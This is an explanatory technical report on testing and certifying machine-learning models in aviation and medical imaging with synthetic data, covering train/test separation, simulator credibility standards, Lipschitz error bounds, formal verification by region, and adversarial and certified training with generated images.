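Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on images from five sources. They put half of the airports in the training set and half in the test set, so no runway appeared in both. They trained five detectors on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports but poorly on images from every other source, so its good results on new airports still depended on the images coming from the same simulator.

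The detector trained on all five sources had the best average, and those trained on four came closer to it than those trained on one. Leaving out a source is therefore a more demanding test than leaving out airports, but its value depends on which sources remain. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and detectors trained on one did reasonably well on the other. Training on Bing Maps already covers much of what an ArcGIS test contains.

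Several synthetic images can also be made from the same real image. Kahaki and colleagues evaluated 160 synthetic pathology images, ten made from the cell outlines in each of 16 real images. They were not training a model, but a random split of these images into training and test sets would put the same arrangements of cells in both. For a claim about new tissue, the set contains only 16 independent examples.

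Real data may not be independent either. *Fixing the Twin* used real scans only for statistics and for validating which corrections to the simulated data helped. On the test scans, the corrections typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of the improvement seen in validation. In the final round for Hannover, they kept about 85 percent, but those validation scans came from the same recording sessions as the test scans, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the corrections would work on scans from a different day.

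How separate test data must be from the data used in development depends on what the developer claims. To claim that a detector works at new airports, the developer must test it at airports absent from training. To claim that it doesn't depend on one simulator's graphics, the developer must also test it on data from a simulator built in a different way. To claim that it works in real service, the developer needs real recordings from places, sessions and sensors that weren't used to train the model, build the generator or choose corrections. EASA's rule against shared data points doesn't ensure enough separation for any of these claims.

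### A standard for simulators and a test for medical images

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, gives car makers an agreed procedure for assessing the simulators they use to test automated driving systems (ISO, 2026). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. It covers open-loop tests, in which the driving system's decisions don't affect what happens next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do.

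The assessment has three levels: how well the test environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard supports approval under UN Regulation No. 185. That regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to show that their test environments are credible. The standard does not replace the regulation's requirements.

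The scope excludes the driving system's performance and the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models. A qualified environment could therefore still contain a camera model that renders rain inaccurately, so the manufacturer has to check the model separately.

A new statistical test assesses whether synthetic medical images can replace patient data in a clinical trial. Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and her colleagues published it in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The test combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as the number of separate pieces and holes. The team compared synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). Gel says the aim is for trials with synthetic data to reach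 the same conclusions as trials with real people. Her team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the method for evaluating devices.

An earlier test by GuanNan Wang and colleagues found systematic gaps between synthetic and real medical images. They also designed a transformation that brings the two closer, according to William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025). Both methods need real images for comparison, so they can't directly validate synthetic images of a condition nobody has recorded.

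### Primary evidence or a guide to real tests

Supporters of synthetic testing argue that some conditions, such as head-on encounters between crewed aircraft, can't be tested any other way. Similarly, it would be irresponsible to X-ray a patient at ten different doses just to compare the images. A simulator can also change one factor while holding everything else fixed. Tushar, Dahal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility of the virtual imaging trials methodology for objective characterization*, argue that simulated trials show which factors drive an AI system's performance and help bridge the gap between experiments and clinical use. On this view, simulation can be the primary evidence where real tests are too dangerous, provided that the simulator has passed a credible assessment.

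Others treat synthetic tests mainly as a way to decide where real tests are needed. EASA prefers real test data, supplemented with synthetic data. Safaei and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a standalone safety certificate. In medicine, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies and concluded that synthetic images work better as a complement to real training data than as a replacement. Models trained only on synthetic images outlined structures less accurately, with a median drop of 10.2 percent in the Dice score, a measure of overlap. This result concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. According to *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, the FDA is still studying the possibilities and limits of adding synthetic data to patient data.

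A simple calculation shows what each side can claim. If a developer runs the same scenes in simulation and in reality, then

> real failure rate = simulated failure rate + a − b

where a is the share of scenes in which the model fails only in reality, and b the share in which it fails only in simulation. When failures are common, simulation makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model fails in 20 percent of scenes. With 300 real tests alone, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. If simulation and reality disagree in only 2 percent of those scenes, adding a very large number of simulated runs reduces the margin to about 1.6 points.

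For rare failures, the benefit disappears. Suppose the model fails in 0.1 percent of millions of simulated runs, and none of 300 paired tests shows a failure in reality but not in simulation. With 95 percent confidence, the rate of such real-only failures is below about 1 percent, so the real failure rate could be as high as 1.1 percent. If the model passed all 300 real tests, those tests alone would give a limit of 1 percent. More simulated runs can't lower the 1.1 percent limit, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs.

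For conditions too dangerous to stage, there are no pairs, and *a* is unknown. Using simulation as primary evidence then requires a reason to expect that *a* stays small. That reason is strong when the result follows from well-tested physics, such as how fast two aircraft approach each other, but much weaker when the result depends on how a particular network responds to an aircraft seen through haze. Developers can sometimes test the uncertain part separately, for instance by filming another aircraft through haze from a safe distance, and simulate only the collision course.

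Simulated failures can help a developer choose which real tests to run, but a developer who follows up only on failures will never discover a false pass. Sorokin and colleagues found false passes only because they reran a sample of passes in a more detailed simulator. A real test program should also include a random sample of the scenes that the model passed in simulation.

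## What added data can do for robustness

Developers often generate data to make a model more robust, but data that make it more robust in one sense may not help in another. Cofer distinguishes three properties that an aviation developer has to demonstrate.

| Property | Inputs concerned | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Inside the ODD, between training examples | The model handles unfamiliar inputs correctly |
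| Stability, or local robustness | Close to a known example | A small change in the input does not cause a large change in the output |
| Robustness | Near the boundary of the ODD | The model handles abnormal inputs acceptably |

Machine learning researchers usually use "robustness" to mean stability. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as unchanged output under "specified perturbations", which could include fog if a developer specifies it. EASA uses "robustness" more broadly, to include rare conditions inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera, as well as inputs outside it. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless the developer says which changes in the input it covers.

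For a classifier f, local robustness at an input x means:

> for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ δ, f(x′) = f(x)

A numerical output may change by up to a chosen tolerance. EASA wants the size of the input change, δ, to reflect the ODD, so δ should be based on something like the sensor's measured noise.

The formula compares the model's outputs only with each other, so a collision-avoidance network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of stability at an input where the model is wrong guarantees only that the model is also wrong at nearby inputs.

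### From coverage to an error bound

Coverage and stability together can limit a model's error everywhere. The Lipschitz constant links them by limiting how fast a function can change. If f has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d.

Let g be the true function, with constant K, and f the model, with constant L. Suppose every input lies within δ of a data point, and the model's error at the data points is at most e. Take any input x and a data point z within δ of it. Then:

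> |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − g(z)| + |g(z) − g(x)|

Between z and x, the model changes by at most Lδ and the true function by at most Kδ, so:

> error at x ≤ e + (L + K)δ

With e = 0.02, L = 3, K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the error can't exceed 0.07 anywhere.

The number of data points needed depends on the number of input variables. If each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is measured by the coordinate that differs most, then with δ = 0.01 each data point covers a cube with sides of 0.02. The developer therefore needs 50 points along each axis.

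| Inputs | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 |
| 5 (as in ACAS Xu) | 312.5 million |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |

A program that labeled a thousand points per second would need about three million years for the last row.

The bound can also turn coverage figures into limits on error. If every VerticalCAS cell that Stefani and colleagues kept contained data, every encounter in those cells would be within 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute and one second of a data point. The bound would not extend to the cells they removed or to the two inputs they merged. Beyond the edge of the data, the permitted error is e + (L + K)d, which grows steadily with the distance d from the outermost data point. Generating some data just outside the ODD therefore protects against inputs slightly over the boundary.

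Both constants are hard to obtain. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives an upper limit on L, but Brau and colleagues note that this limit is usually far too high. The small network in the section on verifiers, y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), has a constant of 1 because its output never changes faster than its input, but multiplying its layers' constants gives √2 × √5, or about 3.2. K has to come from physics or a reference program, because the data can't rule out a spike between two points.

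Some true functions have no Lipschitz constant. In a collision-avoidance table, for example, the best advisory can change abruptly between similar encounters, although the scores used to choose it may change gradually. If they do, the bound applies to the scores. When every score the network computes is within E of its true value, the network chooses the right advisory wherever the best true score is more than 2E better than the second best.

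Cofer lists related techniques for simple avionics functions. One is to analyze the network's slopes to bound its outputs between training points. Another is to round each input in service to the nearest training point, so that the network only receives inputs it was trained on. L then drops out, and the bound becomes e + Kδ.

### Why the bound fails for images

Even a small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and covering the space of such images at δ = 0.01 would take about 10⁵²¹⁹ images. Nearly all of those would be random static with no correct label, so the true function isn't defined for them.

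Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Adding a faint aircraft on the horizon may alter a few pixels slightly but changes the correct answer, while shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel may alter thousands of values and leave the answer the same.

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, and Cofer asks whether developers could measure completeness in "scenario space" instead. A scene description has perhaps a dozen numbers, which is still too many for δ = 0.01 but might be manageable at a coarser resolution. But the bound would need a Lipschitz constant for the renderer and the network together, and a rendered image can change suddenly, for instance when a truck moves a few centimeters and reveals a pedestrian. The bound would also apply only to rendered images, so the simulation-to-reality gap would remain.

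### Proving accuracy region by region

A single constant for the whole network is wasteful, because the network may be steep in one part of the ODD and nearly flat in the rest. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a Collins Aerospace method that avoids it. The method is for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs:

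1. Divide the input space into regions.
2. For each region, state the property that the network's error is below a threshold at every point.
3. Try to prove the property with a verifier.
4. Where the proof fails, generate new data, divide the region more finely and try again. Heuristics choose the divisions that need the least new data.

A verifier can bound the network's output over a region, but the error also depends on the true function, which the developer knows only at the data points. The developer can use K to bound the true function between those points. Suppose K is 2, the threshold is 0.25, and the region extends 0.1 to either side of a data point.

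| Region | True value at center | True function | Network output | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 3.10 | 2.90 to 3.30 | 3.00 to 3.40 | 0.50 |
| Left half | 3.05 | 2.95 to 3.15 | 3.00 to 3.15 | 0.20 |
| Right half | 3.20 | 3.10 to 3.30 | 3.15 to 3.40 | 0.30 |

The proof fails for the region as a whole. After the developer computes two new true values, the proof succeeds for the left half, but the right half must be divided further and needs more data.

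A failed proof may only mean that the bounds are too loose. But if the network's error at a new data point exceeds the threshold, that point is a counterexample, and the network needs retraining. The method treats a region as having too little data if the data don't suffice to prove that the error there is small, so it can identify gaps without arbitrary bins.

A completed proof bounds the error over the whole input space. Unlike the statistical bounds in EASA's guidance, this bound has no confidence level and doesn't assume that the data follow the distribution of inputs in operation. But the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

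Clavière demonstrated the method on a neural network for avionics. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to pilots, also seems suited to it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the function replaces a computationally intensive algorithm with a compact network, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration has agreed on a way to show that it complies with the rules. In a case like this, the original algorithm can supply the true value for any new input, so generating extra data requires only computing time.

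If proofs cover only some regions, their value depends on how often the system operates there. The same is true when proofs are combined with statistical bounds, as in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024). If proofs rule out failures in regions that contain 99 percent of encounters, the failure rate is at most 1 percent. Tiny neighborhoods around individual test images contain almost none of the images that a camera will record, so proofs about them add little.

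### When stability and accuracy conflict

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) tested the stability of a neural network that is an Airbus research prototype. The network predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, in place of a slow physical simulation. It counts as stable if changing each load by up to 5 percent changes each predicted stress by at most 5 percent, or by at most 1 unit if the stress's original size was 10 or less.

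Stability was checked at 1,000 test points, first with attacks and then with verifiers. A network trained for only two passes through the data was stable at 558 points, and one trained for 500 passes was stable at 552. Training much longer on the same data therefore did not improve stability.

A perfectly accurate model could also fail this requirement. Suppose a stress equals 2a − b, where the loads a and b are both 100, so the stress is 100. If a rises by 5 percent and b falls by 5 percent, the true stress becomes 115, a change of 15 percent. Training the network to be stable at that point would make it less accurate.

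*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes two ways to train a network for stability. Data augmentation adds attacked versions of training inputs to the dataset. Each altered input keeps its original label or is labeled with the network's own prediction, clipped to the permitted range. Certified training adds a penalty based on a verifier's bounds. For five especially unstable outputs, separate networks with certified training reduced the rate of successful attacks by 5 to 10 percent compared with earlier models.

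Both labels in the augmentation method assume that the true stress changes little. Labels from an oracle, in this case the original simulation, would take more computation, but they wouldn't train the network to give stable predictions where the true stress changes a lot.

### Generated images in adversarial training

Most evidence that generated data improve robustness comes from image classifiers, where robustness means stability under small pixel changes. The standard method is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the loss on the worst altered version of each training image:

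> minimize Σ (highest loss on any x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ δ)

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use typical attack settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The attack takes ten steps, each moving every color value by 2/255 of its range in the direction that increases the loss, and no value can change by more than 8/255 in total. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. This is much like finding counterexamples and retraining on them in a loop, but with a quick attack instead of a verifier.

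Adversarial training is prone to overfitting. After some time, robustness on test images declines while the training loss keeps falling. Huang and colleagues describe adding large numbers of diffusion-generated images to the training data as arguably the most effective remedy so far.

Adding generated images to the training data can make a network more robust. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used 100 million generated images to reach a robust accuracy of 66.1 percent on CIFAR-10, meaning that their best network classified 66.1 percent of test images correctly even under attack. This was about nine percentage points above the previous best without additional real images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7 percent with half as many images from a better generator.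 In October 2026, Brau and colleagues cited a result of 74 percent with 300 million images, 6,000 times the number of real training images. They describe the gains as logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds roughly the same small amount.

Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal representations to guide the classifier's training. In experiments with 1 million to 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images, this improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. The representations therefore contained useful information that the classifier had not learned from the generated images alone.

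These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

### Generated images in certified training

Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower limit. It counts only test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every change up to a given size. One way to get such proofs cheaply is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance, its prediction can't change within this radius:

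> radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the radius is 0.21. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a 2026 paper, methods of this type have been the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 when every color value may change by up to 8/255.

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues found that adding generated images raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.95 percentage points for changes of up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance, and by 1.39 points for changes of up to 8/255 in every value. Models with a bigger difference between training and test accuracy benefited more, which suggests that the extra images mainly reduce overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite later gains of up to 8 percent.

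*LipNeXt* (2026) further supports this explanation. As its network grew, accuracy on unaltered images rose but certified accuracy fell, and the researchers added generated images to counter the decline. AOL Large, an older network in the same comparison trained without generated images, has a certified accuracy of 64.0 percent at 36/255 and 49.0 percent at 108/255.

The guaranteed distances are small. A Euclidean distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

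### What the image experiments show about formal generation

None of these generated images came from a formal method. According to *LipShiFT* (2025), the CIFAR-10 set it uses came from a diffusion model that produced 500,000 images for each of the ten classes. The only requirement was that each image belong to its class, and no one proved that it did. No one listed the conditions missing from the real photographs or checked that the new images included them.

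The diffusion models in the standard recipe learned only from the classifier's data set, so the generated images add variety mostly within the range of the original photographs. The results show that sampling familiar conditions much more densely can make a classifier more stable, but they don't establish whether filling gaps has the same effect or whether formally generated images would work better or worse. A fair test would train two classifiers with the same number of extra images, one with images that imitate the existing data and the other with images that fill listed gaps, and compare their stability inside and outside those gaps.

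### From small changes to fog and new runways

A guarantee against small pixel changes covers almost no fog. In a simple model, uniform fog mixes each pixel with the fog's own color:

> new value = t · old value + (1 − t) · fog color

White fog that lets through a share t of the light changes a black pixel by 1 − t, so a limit of 8/255 allows t to fall only to 0.969. Visibility here means the distance at which t falls to 5 percent. For a runway 1 kilometer away, the limit corresponds to a visibility of about 94 kilometers, which is a clear day. If visibility is 1 kilometer, the same pixel changes by 242 brightness levels, about 30 times the limit.

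In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and reduced contrast. Noise consists of fine detail (high frequencies), whereas fog changes brightness gradually across the image (low frequencies). Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

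The size of the changes used in training matters too. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, found that adversarial training is a strong baseline against such corruptions overall when the limit on the size of the changes is well chosen. However, the limit that gives the best robustness to attacks may not be the best one for weather.

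*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to artificial degradations transferred little or not at all to natural differences between data sets, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Most techniques did little to improve robustness to these natural differences. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data sets, which helped in several cases but left most of the loss in accuracy.

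Stability under small changes carries over better to unfamiliar kinds of images. *OODRobustBench* (2023), by Li, Wang and colleagues, evaluated 706 adversarially trained or otherwise robust models. Those that resisted attacks better on familiar kinds of images also tended to do so on unfamiliar ones, although robustness dropped severely. This result concerns whether a model resists small changes to an image taken in fog, for example, not whether the fog itself causes errors.

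Under the formula above, all foggy versions of one photograph differ only in t, so a developer can generate images across the range of t and try to prove that the model behaves correctly over that range. About 50 evenly spaced images put every value of t within 0.01 of an example. A verifier can treat t as the only input and check its range in smaller intervals. A successful proof would cover every density of uniform fog on that photograph, to the extent that the formula describes real fog. No comparable formula turns one runway into another, so a developer who wants a model to work at new airports needs images of more airports.
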